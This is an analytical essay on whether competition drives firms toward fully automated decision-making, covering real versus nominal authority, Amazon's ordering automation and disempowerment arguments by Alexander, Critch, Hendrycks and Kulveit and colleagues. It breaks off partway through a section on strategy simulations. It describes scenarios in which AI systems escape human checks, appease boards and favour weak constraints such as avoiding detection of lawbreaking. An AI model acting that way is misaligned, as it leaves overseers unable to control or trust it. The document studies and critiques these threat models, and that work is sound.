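# Does market competition push firms toward fully automated decision-making?

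## What it means for a firm's decisions to be fully automated

For decades, firms have let software make some of their decisions, such as setting airline fares, scoring loan applicants and ordering stock for large retailers. AI systems that can plan and carry out long tasks now raise the question of whether software might one day choose which markets a firm enters or which rivals it buys. Some writers expect competition to force this change. They argue from market selection, the process by which more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink or close. If firms that hand decisions to software earn more, selection should lead to convergence, meaning that nearly all surviving firms in an industry make decisions the same way. Critics reply that human control often earns firms at least as much as it costs, that inefficient firms can last for decades, and that owners, courts and insurers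 have their own reasons to keep people involved.

The two sides often mean different things by automation. A company can automate a task but leave the decision to a manager, and even if it automates the decision, its owners can remain firmly in control.

### Who decides in a company

Shareholders own a company but decide little of what it does. They elect a board of directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the corporate charter. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest commitments. Executives run the business, and managers below them decide on prices, orders and hiring. Each level can delegate to the one beneath it, but only within limits. Directors, for instance, owe legal duties that they cannot simply pass on.

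A strategic decision commits much of a firm's resources and is hard to reverse, as when a firm enters a market, buys a company or sets the budget. An operational decision is a frequent, bounded choice within a strategy, such as one price, one order or one loan. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) borrow an analogy in which strategy is designing and building a car, and tactics are how one drives it. In their example, Ryanair's managers made a strategic choice to fly point to point from secondary airports with a single type of aircraft, which shaped the airline's later decisions. Setting the fare for one seat on one flight is a tactical decision, and an algorithm makes it. The line between the two is not sharp, because thousands of small price cuts can add up to a price war that nobody chose.

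### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart shows who has formal authority, the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished this from real authority, which is effective control over what the organisation decides. Real authority usually lies with whoever has the information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less than the subordinate is better off approving the subordinate's proposal than guessing, as long as their aims do not conflict too much.

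Their model makes this exact. A principal (the boss) learns what the possible projects are worth with probability E, and pays a cost g(E) in time and effort that climbs ever more steeply. An agent (the subordinate) learns the same thing with probability e. An informed principal picks her best project, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their aims agree. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is therefore

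EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The agent has real authority in the (1 − E)e of cases where he knows and she does not.

The agent can also be software. Suppose an executive must approve a hundred new shop sites a year, has time to investigate ten of them properly, and signs whatever the model recommends on the rest. If the model reaches a recommendation for 95% of sites, then E is 0.1 and e is 0.95. The executive signs every approval but really decides ten cases. The model decides about 85, and the remaining few lapse.

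Differentiating the payoff with respect to E shows that the gain from a little more checking is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, that gain is 0.55B when the model has an answer half the time and 0.145B when it has one 95 per cent of the time. The better model cuts the gain by about three quarters, so even an executive who isn't lazy has good reason to check less. Doubt about α ought to keep her checking. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but an executive with a new system has to estimate it, and checking is the main way to do so.

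They also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while the boss keeps formal authority. These include overload, when the boss has too many matters to look into, and urgency, when there is no time to examine them thoroughly. Software makes both worse because it can produce proposals faster than anyone can study them.

The model only partly applies to software. It assumes an employee who works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him, which is not true of a program. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) goes further and argues that an AI agent has no interest in gathering authority for its own sake, so the gap between the right to decide and actual control moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. An engineer who sets the penalty for running out of stock, for example, has real power over what a retailer buys. But α can fall below 1 even when the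 agent does not seek authority, if its target is slightly wrong. Economists call this an agency problem, in which a person or system acting for an owner has different aims from the owner or better information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers still give final approval.

### From advice to no review

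Several arrangements fall between a manager who decides alone and a machine that nobody watches, and they differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What a person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends | Makes the decision | No decision |
| Approval | Prepares each decision | Approves or refuses each one | No decision |
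| Veto | Decides, and acts unless stopped | May step in | The decision takes effect |
| Later review | Decides and acts | Examines results afterwards | The decision stands |
| No review | Decides and acts | Nothing | The decision stands |

A human check is a step at which a person can stop or change an automated decision before it takes effect. The check may require a person's approval, or it may let the decision proceed unless a person vetoes it. Reviewing a decision after it has taken effect is not a human check. Such a review may be enough for a stock order, since next week's order can correct this week's, but it is much less useful for a strategic decision such as an acquisition, which a firm cannot easily undo once it has paid.

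Either kind of check can become nominal oversight, which formally exists but almost never changes an outcome. A low override rate alone does not prove that this has happened, since the software may be right. It also matters whether the person had the time and information to disagree, and what consequences they would have faced for doing so.

Decision-making is fully automated, in the strict sense, when software makes and carries out decisions, including strategic ones, and no person approves them or can in practice overturn them. Much of the management literature uses a looser standard. Bohnsack and de Wet describe a path from the established firm through the "AI-augmented" firm and the firm with a "human in the loop" to the "autonomous business model". Even in that last stage, people keep high-level strategic oversight, and Bohnsack and de Wet stress in a footnote that people never cede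 control. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's account of firms delegating strategic reasoning to AI and eventually removing the human from the loop. If the footnote is taken literally, the final stage is a company that has automated its operations but leaves its strategy to people.

### Amazon takes its hands off the wheel

Amazon's retail business went through most of these arrangements within a few years. Its vendor managers once worked out how much of a brand's detergent each warehouse needed, agreed a price with the maker and placed the order. By 2011 the company's revenue had reached nearly $48 billion. In Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, Deepak Bhatia, who joined that year and became head of its supply-chain software group, recalls that the teams managing inventory already had only an "illusion of control". These teams had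 therefore lost part of their real authority before their decisions were automated.

Amazon at first used forecasting software to advise its vendor managers. Alex Kantrowitz, in a book excerpt published by TheWrap as *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, dates the effort to 2012, when staff called it Project Yoda. Textbook machine-learning methods could handle perhaps a thousand products, but Amazon had 20 million. The engineers tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of the human staff. When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon added them to the vendor managers' tools, but the managers still placed the orders.

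In the published accounts, the next stage gave buyers a veto, with no period in between when they approved each machine-made order. Amazon ran randomised trials over several months, beginning with media products, in which buyers managed some items in the old way and algorithms managed others. Staff could override the algorithms but did so only a small percentage of the time, according to Amazon Science. Around 2014, someone at a senior meeting proposed making whole categories "100% automated", and someone else predicted chaos. The company went ahead, and by its own account more items stayed in stock and costs fell.

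Elsewhere in the business, managers could still override the software, but doing so became harder. People familiar with the programme described the change in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). At first, a manager who heard that a brand was planning a marketing blitz could raise the order to meet demand the algorithm did not expect. Later, anyone who overrode the system had to justify it. In 2015 Project Yoda became "Hands off the Wheel". Senior leaders set high targets for the share of retail actions to be done without human involvement, and Kantrowitz reports that some interventions needed a category manager's approval. Those rules probably prevented many pointless changes, but they also made it harder for managers to step in when they knew something the software did not.

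Amazon then automated negotiation with suppliers. By about 2016, suppliers who wanted a place in its short "lightning deals" logged into a portal instead of calling a vendor manager. The portal determined whether Amazon would accept the offer and how many units it would take.

Vendor managers stayed in the process as "more auditors than doers", according to a second excerpt from Kantrowitz, TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*. They correct what goes into the system and leave the output alone. When the software kept misjudging demand for basic items such as white socks, Ralf Herbrich, then Amazon's director of machine learning, ordered a review of its inputs. The review found 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings, and standardising them fixed the forecasts. Later review worked in this case, but it takes a lot of labour. Amazon says the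 system forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day, and one of its vice presidents told Amazon Science that answering a single question about why stock levels had changed could take hundreds of person-hours.

Amazon automated its ordering almost completely, but executives still made the strategic decisions. They chose to automate, set the targets, bought the grocer Whole Foods in 2017 and promised one-day delivery in 2019. To inform that promise, the company used a simulation called Mechanical Sensei to estimate how much extra inventory one-day delivery would need and how it would affect shipping costs.

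### Work, decisions and control

"AI will run companies" can mean that machines do the work, that machines make the decisions, or that owners no longer control the firm. People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence of another.

A firm can automate work while people still make the decisions. Bohnsack and de Wet describe Swan AI, an Israeli startup whose three founders aim for $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else. For client firms, its software finds possible customers, writes to them and books meetings. The client chooses whom to target, and a human salesperson closes the deal. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes the same distinction in theory, since its account of when AI replaces human work leaves open who holds formal authority afterwards.

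Headcount is therefore a poor measure of how far a firm has automated its decisions. Amazon (2020) said that Hands off the Wheel was meant to automate tasks and reassign people, though one former employee told Kantrowitz that some product categories had shrunk from twelve staff to three. When the company cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, it said it wanted to reduce layers and "increase ownership", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026). Cutting managers may give those who remain more authority. Efficiency gains are also a poor measure. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that a new ordering system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba cut the time goods sat in stock by one to two days, with no distinguishable change in how often items ran out. The new system was compared with an older algorithm, so the gain doesn't show whether machines order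 better than human buyers.

People can also keep control of a firm while machines make some of its decisions. In its antitrust complaint against Amazon, the FTC (2023), the US competition regulator, alleges that a pricing algorithm named Project Nessie raised prices where it predicted that rival shops would follow. The FTC says the algorithm set the prices of more than 8 million items that customers bought in April 2018 alone. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, paused it when media attention was high, and widened its use in 2017 to help close a projected profit shortfall. Amazon disputes the alleged purpose, and its spokesman said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, according to Insurance Journal (2023). In both accounts, executives decided whether to run an algorithm that set prices.

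Being able to turn a system off gives a firm less control if the firm cannot operate without it. Amazon could pause Nessie, its pricing algorithm, and keep selling. Going back to ordering stock manually would be much harder, because many of the former buyers have moved to other jobs and the catalogue is too large for staff to handle by hand. Such dependence is the most plausible way for automated decisions to lead to a loss of control, and it can happen without the system resisting shutdown.

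Owners can lose control of a firm without automation. Aghion and Tirole thought it commonplace that shareholders have limited control over boards, that top executives may dominate boards, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Anyone who claims that AI will take control from owners has to account for how little control many owners have now.

### Hard cases

An index fund automates its operations but not its strategic decisions. It buys the shares in a published index in proportion to their weights, so nobody at the fund picks stocks, and a simple rule is enough to make its daily decisions. People wrote the rules of the index beforehand, and people at the fund company chose which index to follow and what fee to charge.

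When a trading program buys and sells within milliseconds, each trade is fully automated because nobody has time to stop it. People still control the strategy if they decide how much capital the program may risk, which markets it may enter and what loss shuts it down, but only while those limits constrain the program. If it can lose most of the firm's capital before the shutdown triggers, its operational decisions have become strategic ones. If a second program sets the limits, strategic decisions are automated too.

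A company with a human board and no human managers is the hardest case to classify, and so far it exists only in small trials and in fiction. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes many such firms. In most of the countries it covers, the law still requires human directors, but people in these "human-required" roles increasingly use AI for much or all of their work. Whether such a company is fully automated depends on what its board knows. Directors who employ their own analysts and sometimes send a plan back have real authority over strategy, even if software does everything below them. If the forecasts, options and board papers all come from the system the directors are supposed to oversee, E is close to zero and their votes are nominal oversight. The two companies could have identical charters, so to tell them apart an outsider would need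 records of how often each board changed a proposal and where it got the information to do so.

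## The argument that competition removes people from control

Most writers who expect firms to end up without human decision-makers think this will happen through a series of choices, each sensible for the firm that makes it, without anyone setting out to remove people. The argument took shape between 2016 and 2025, mostly in essays and papers on the dangers of advanced AI. Its proponents grew much more confident over those years but offered little new evidence about firms.

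### One profitable step at a time

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an early version of this argument in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). He imagined a company that makes electric car batteries. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customer is a mother driving her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a superintelligent program that runs businesses. Each step raises profits. Later an automated investment fund buys the company, whose batteries now power trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone, which Alexander called an "ascended economy".

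The essay extends an old worry about workers to managers and then to owners. It assumes that replacing the chief executive is profitable, since it stipulates that the replacement is superintelligent, and it hardly mentions rival firms. The closest it comes to discussing competition is Alexander's remark that an automated fund would have an edge over Wall Street because it would pay no fees to human managers.

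Alexander was also unsure that owners would lose control. He reasoned that because people financed the first companies, any chain of companies owning other companies should end with human "stockholders of last resort". He worried more that goals would drift along the chain, with each of a hundred layers slightly misaligned with the one above it. If each layer kept 99% of the alignment of the one before, only about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. He doubted the whole scenario because he expected superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

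*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could remove people from control of companies. In his story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a client's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so more of them automate, some all the way up to the chief executive. The automated companies close deals faster and increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They still have boards, but the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

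Trade between automated companies adds a pressure that the battery example lacks. A slow firm could lose its suppliers and customers as well as its market share, because a partner that closes deals in seconds has little reason to wait a week for a board meeting.

Critch told the story several times, changing the details but not the ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract them, and stricter countries must then do the same or fall behind. Critch compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off. On this view, shutting down or reforming one company would achieve little, because competition would push another into its place.

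But these stories don't provide separate evidence for their shared ending, because in all of them automating decisions makes a company more productive and lagging companies can't hold out. One reader, who ranked the post among the most important ever written on AI risk, still objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automated companies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why a company that served its shareholders would maximise production at all.

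### How a firm gives up its checks

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggested that firms would remove working human checks once an AI system had built up a good record. In the paper's scenario, people check the system's output carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the firm drops the oversight "in the name of efficiency". A company whose AI has written successful advertisements from detailed instructions starts asking it simply for a new campaign. Because broader tasks require more powers, the company gives the AI access to bank accounts and the right to hire and fire. Hendrycks wrote that companies that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

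The account of what happens inside the firm is plausible, and Amazon's ordering system partly followed this pattern. It also fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a boss gains less from checking as the subordinate becomes better informed. But a firm can learn from its record only if it makes similar decisions often. A retailer that runs a thousand campaigns can find out within months whether its software needs supervision, while a manufacturer that buys a rival every ten years has almost no record to learn from, and the market may change before it has one.

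Hendrycks then extended the argument from the single firm to the whole population of AI systems, using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies use different ones, copy those that work and drop those that don't. Hendrycks expected selection to favour systems with weak constraints. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes make more money.

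These conditions are easy to satisfy, and they leave open which traits will spread. Hendrycks cited the Price equation, a general formula for selection, and it helps to write out its simplest form for firms. Let z be the share of strategic decisions that a firm makes without a human check, and let w be the factor by which the firm grows in a year. If no firm changes its habits, the industry average of z, weighted by the size of the firms, changes over the year by

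Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is average growth. Selection removes checks only if firms without them grow faster, so that the covariance is positive. If the unchecked firms make a few ruinous acquisitions, it could be negative, and selection would then favour the checks.

Even when the covariance is positive, selection through growth can be very slow. Suppose that firms with checks produce half of an industry's output and grow by 2% a year, while firms without checks produce the other half and grow by 3%. The unchecked firms would need about 225 years to reach 90% of output. If they grew by 12% a year instead, they would need about 23 years.

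Imitation can work much faster. In one of Hendrycks's examples, Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost out to Google's Chrome, but Microsoft survived and built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology. Firms may converge in the same way, by copying a rival instead of being driven out of business by it. To do this, managers have to recognise that the rival is ahead because it dropped its checks and not for some other reason. Copying a whole organisation is also much harder than copying software, although the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that firms run by AI could be copied in full.

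Hendrycks's main evidence that competition erodes safety comes from AI research. Developers moved from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules a person could inspect, to systems that learn for themselves and are much harder to understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that a board would give up its vote on an acquisition. Hendrycks also conceded that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition and therefore the selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) briefly restates his argument and, like the original, treats the greater fitness of AI as close to settled.

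The most direct application of the argument to corporate decisions is a single paragraph, headed "Competitive Pressure", in *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They expect AI to make better and faster decisions, both strategic and operational, about investments, supply chains and the allocation of resources. They also expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, perhaps so serious that they can't compete. They cite two books on AI in business for the claim about better decisions, but no source for the claim about oversight.

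The second claim does not follow from the first. A company with strict oversight can buy the same AI as its rivals and ask it for the same recommendations. It has to pay reviewers, wait for their decisions, and forgo the good proposals they wrongly reject, but it avoids the losses from the bad ones they stop. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the benefits of oversight often to outweigh the drawbacks.

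Kulveit and colleagues list other pressures. Software is cheap to copy and works without rest. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow labour rules for people, but few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI. Once a firm expects to automate a kind of work, it has less reason to train people in it, a pressure they call "anticipatory disinvestment". This disinvestment can make automation hard to reverse even before it happens, because a firm that stops training planners may later have nobody on staff who can check a plan.

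Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go furthest, arguing in *The future of AI is already written* that economic incentives have already fixed the course of technology and that people can only speed it up or slow it down. They write for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. They argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

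That argument is about jobs, and it is much weaker when applied to strategy. A firm sets one main budget a year and would gain little from being able to set a thousand. Human attention would become a serious bottleneck only if AI led firms to make strategic decisions far more often than they do now.

### The four premises

Put together, these accounts rest on four premises:

1. Automated decisions become better, cheaper or faster than decisions that a person can stop.
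2. Firms that use them displace the rest, or force the rest to copy them.
3. Owners and managers will not or cannot hold back.
4. Law does not stop them.

The argument works only if all four premises hold for strategic decisions. If they hold only for decisions about prices, orders and loans, competition will produce many more firms like Amazon, where operations are automated and executives still choose the strategy.

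The authors defend the premise about law in different ways. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing service with no company behind it, which takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays strangers to run its software. A government could arrest the programmer, but the service would keep running. Critch pointed to competition between countries to attract business. Kulveit and colleagues argued that the more value an oversight rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. Each of these could happen, but none of the authors estimates how often.

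### A game between two firms

A small game shows how the premises fit together. Two rival firms each earn 10 while people check their automated decisions. If only one firm drops its checks, it gains 3, of which 1 is a real saving and 2 is business taken from its rival. If both drop their checks, neither takes business from the other, and each gains only the saving of 1.

Unchecked decisions also go wrong more often. Each firm that drops its checks causes an expected loss of 6. The firm bears a share s of that loss through damages, fines and lost assets, and the public bears the rest. The table gives the first firm's profit and then the second's.

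| | Any s | s = 1/3 | s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their checks | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Only the first drops them | 13 − 6s / 8 | 11 / 8 | 9 / 8 |
| Both drop them | 11 − 6s / 11 − 6s | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 |

When s is 1/3, a firm does better without checks whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps its checks, the firm gets 11 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If the rival drops its checks, the firm gets 9 by dropping its own and 8 by keeping them. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Both drop their checks and get 9 each, although each would get 10 if both kept them, and the public loses another 8.

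When s is 2/3, both firms keep their checks. A firm that dropped them would get a payoff of 9 instead of 10 if its rival kept its checks, and 7 instead of 8 if its rival dropped them too. The threshold is s = 1/2, because dropping the checks always adds 3 to a firm's payoff and subtracts 6s.

Competition raises that threshold. A single owner of both firms would gain nothing by shifting business from one to the other, so it would compare a saving of 1 with a cost of 6s and drop the checks only if s were below 1/6. When s is between 1/6 and 1/2, the checks disappear only because the firms compete. When s is below 1/6, both firms are better off without checks, and only the public has reason to object.

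The result depends on the numbers, which are invented. If human checks prevented an expected loss of only 0.5 instead of 6, removing them would save more than it cost, and everyone together would be better off in total. The game gives firms a reason to drop their checks, but it doesn't show that firms that keep them will go out of business. At s = 1/3, a firm that keeps its checks against an unchecked rival earns 8 instead of the 9 it could earn by dropping them, and it can survive on 8 unless its investors or lenders insist on more.

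Firms also compete repeatedly. Suppose the two firms play every year, can see each other's checks, and would each drop their own for good if the other did. At s = 1/3, a firm that dropped its checks would gain 1 this year and lose 1 in every later year. It would keep them as long as it valued next year's profit at more than half of this year's. This restraint breaks down if firms can't observe how their rivals make decisions.

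### The same trap in layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, worked out a formal model of a similar trap. In their model, N identical firms each decide what fraction of their tasks to hand to AI. A task costs the wage w if a person does it and a smaller amount c if AI does. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate set by a number k. Workers who lose their jobs also spend less. If they used to spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and other income replaces a fraction η of their lost wages, each automated task reduces the industry's sales by

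ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firm that automates the task keeps the whole saving, w − c, but bears only 1/N of the lost sales, ℓ. It therefore automates a fraction (w − c − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms maximised their joint profit, they would automate only (w − c − ℓ)/k. The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms.

With w = 1, k = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, ℓ is 0.35. A monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, two competing firms about 53% each, and a very large number of firms close to 70% each. Foresight doesn't prevent this, because automating that much is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. Better AI widens the gap. Each firm hopes to outsell its rivals, but those gains cancel out when all of them improve together, like the 2 that moves between the firms in the simpler game.

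Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also compared remedies. A universal basic income or a tax on profits doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task, so firms automate as much as before. Voluntary agreements fail because each member gains by breaking them and rivals can't verify how much a firm has automated. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss of ℓ(1 − 1/N) that the firm imposes on others, fully closes the gap.

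The model concerns labour rather than decisions, and all the damage in it comes from lost wages. A company that stops asking its directors to approve acquisitions cuts hardly any wages, so ℓ is close to zero for that choice and this particular trap disappears. The general point that firms go too far when they keep the gain and share the damage still applies, but the damage falls on different people. Layoffs reduce rival firms' sales, so an industry might welcome a tax that restrained everyone. When unchecked decisions harm the public, firms may unite against such a tax.

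The evidence for the labour version is also thin so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement has not reached the scale at which profits would visibly fall, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than a crisis. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little.

### Does resistance only cause delay?

These accounts contain little about people who fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this his main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios. He argues that they include only positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the next, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and act. The Luddites, who were English textile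 workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier generations of displaced workers.

This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that resistance would fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and states could use AI to suppress unrest. But Jedlička is right that they give little reason why resistance must fail. In the two-firm game with s at 1/3, dropping the checks raises a firm's payoff by only 1, so a boycott that lowered the payoff by slightly more than 1 would change the firm's decision.

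However, his examples apply better to automating work than to automating decisions. Weavers and screenwriters fought for their livelihoods, but few people would riot to keep chief executives in charge of approving mergers. Executives and directors have the most to lose from automated strategy, and they can resist it without sabotage because they already have the formal authority to refuse it.

Barnett and colleagues reply to all such objections that resistance delays a technology but does not prevent it. They begin with examples of simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such cases suggest that someone will invent a thing soon after it becomes possible, but they are weaker evidence about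 what people will do with it afterwards. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

The essay's examples of failed control include Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded by taking the designs abroad. They also include the United States' attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which it abandoned within five years as the software spread over the internet. In both cases a government was trying to keep a technology from people who wanted it and could get it elsewhere. These are good precedents for the claim that no country can keep capable AI to itself, but they are weaker evidence that a rule about how companies make decisions would fail, because a company has an address, accounts and directors whom a court can summon.

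The printing press only partly supports the reply. Catholic monarchs failed to stop the spread of Protestantism, as Barnett and colleagues say, but Spain and Italy combined censorship with persecution and stayed Catholic. Those rulers also licensed printers instead of banning them, so they adopted the press but regulated it. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since they offer an enormous advantage and states have no higher authority to restrain them. Nine countries have them today, but many others could have built them and chose not to, and South Africa dismantled its own.

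Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample, and say the reason is that cloning would take decades or longer to yield an advantage. They attribute the decline of nuclear power in the United States to coal, gas and other substitutes that work about as well for nearly the same price. With these exceptions, they claim only that efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match, which is narrower than the essay's title suggests. The claim is also hard to refute, because a restriction that still holds after fifty years may count as only a delay.

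For firms, the narrower claim depends on how much a company gains by removing the human check from an AI system it already uses. If the check costs little and takes a few days, the supervised system is a close substitute for the unsupervised one. By the essay's reasoning, a rule requiring the check should then be about as easy to sustain as the limits on nuclear power.

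## Whether AI makes better strategic decisions than executives

The argument from competition assumes that automated decisions become better, cheaper or faster than decisions that a person can stop. Software is plainly faster and cheaper. Amazon could run randomised trials on stock orders to find out whether software also chose better, but a firm can't do the same with its acquisitions. Researchers have still run several tests of AI on strategy since 2024. In those tests, AI did best when someone else had drawn up the options and worst when it had to run a shop.

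### Why strategy is hard to score

If software made good acquisitions 60% of the time and executives 50% of the time, a researcher would need to see nearly 400 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A large retailer places that many inventory orders within minutes, but a company that buys one rival a year would take almost four centuries to make that many acquisitions.

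The results of each decision also take years to arrive, and they depend partly on luck and on how rivals react. A sound price cut can fail because a competitor matches it. Nobody sees what would have happened if the firm had chosen differently. Owners may also disagree on what success means, since a firm can raise this year's profit by cancelling the research it will need in ten years.

Given these difficulties, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, predicts that firms will first hand AI the strategic tasks whose results they can measure, whether or not those tasks need the deepest reasoning. Delegation also becomes easier when a firm can limit or reverse its losses, state its goal precisely and hold someone accountable.

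Researchers can get around the shortage of decisions by pooling many firms' records. In one study from the special issue, models trained on past acquisitions outperformed human decision-makers at predicting how the stock market would react to a deal. But that reaction is only investors' first opinion, and it may take years to learn whether they were right.

### Forecasting which ventures will succeed

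The best evidence that AI can beat people at a strategic task comes from a forecasting tournament. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected the forecasts within 72 hours in the autumn of 2025, while fundraising was still open, so nobody could look up the results.

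Each of about 20 language models compared every pair of 30 projects, in both orders, and predicted which one would raise more money. The researchers ranked the projects for each model by number of wins across its 870 comparisons. They also recruited 346 managers online, who made three comparisons each, and pooled their answers into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects from printed sheets, on camera and without software. The models, managers and investors all read the same 500-word summaries, which left out the product's name and the money raised so far.

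| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The rank correlation is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. If d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual place, and n is the number of projects, it equals

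1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For 30 projects, a score of 0.74 means the forecaster typically ranked a project about 6 places too high or too low. The best investor was off by about 9 places, and a random guess would be off by about 12.

The gap between the best model and the pooled managers is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the best model and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Choosing the best of 20 models after seeing their scores also overstates the models' performance, though most versions of GPT-5 scored nearly as well, between 0.67 and 0.71. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, without human participants, the models' scores fell somewhat and their order changed, but the leaders stayed near the top.

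The last column of the table shows how much money a forecaster's top five picks raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. By this measure, the pooled managers did as well as many of the leading models, despite ranking poorly overall. Two projects, a control ring for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the money that went to the five most successful projects, so any forecaster who put both in their top five scored well. An investor cares much more about finding those two than about correctly ranking a project that raised $10 below one that raised $50.

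The three investors were MBA students or recent graduates, and none of the human opponents was an executive judging their own industry with their own information. Everyone also read summaries written by GPT-5, which may have favored the models. Even a decisive win over executives would support only part of the premise, because a board can buy the same forecast and still make the decision itself.

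### Running a simulated company

An early simulation also favoured AI. In 2024, 344 people played a game in which they ran a car company, with data based on real prices, sales and economic shocks such as the Covid pandemic. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that AI earned more profit and won more market share than the human players but coped badly with unpredictable disruptions. The researchers concluded that AI should help chief executives plan but could not take over their full responsibility. One of the four researchers founded the company that designed the game, and another worked there. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but it is still worth testing whether newer ones fail in the same way, since firms may most need good judgement in unprecedented conditions.

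Allen and McDonald (2026) ran a larger test in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, with a game that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. An established battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a newer technology brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery. Sales of the new one can grow very fast, but only after several years of steady funding. Players get fired if their forecasts are badly wrong or if they lose money three years in a row.

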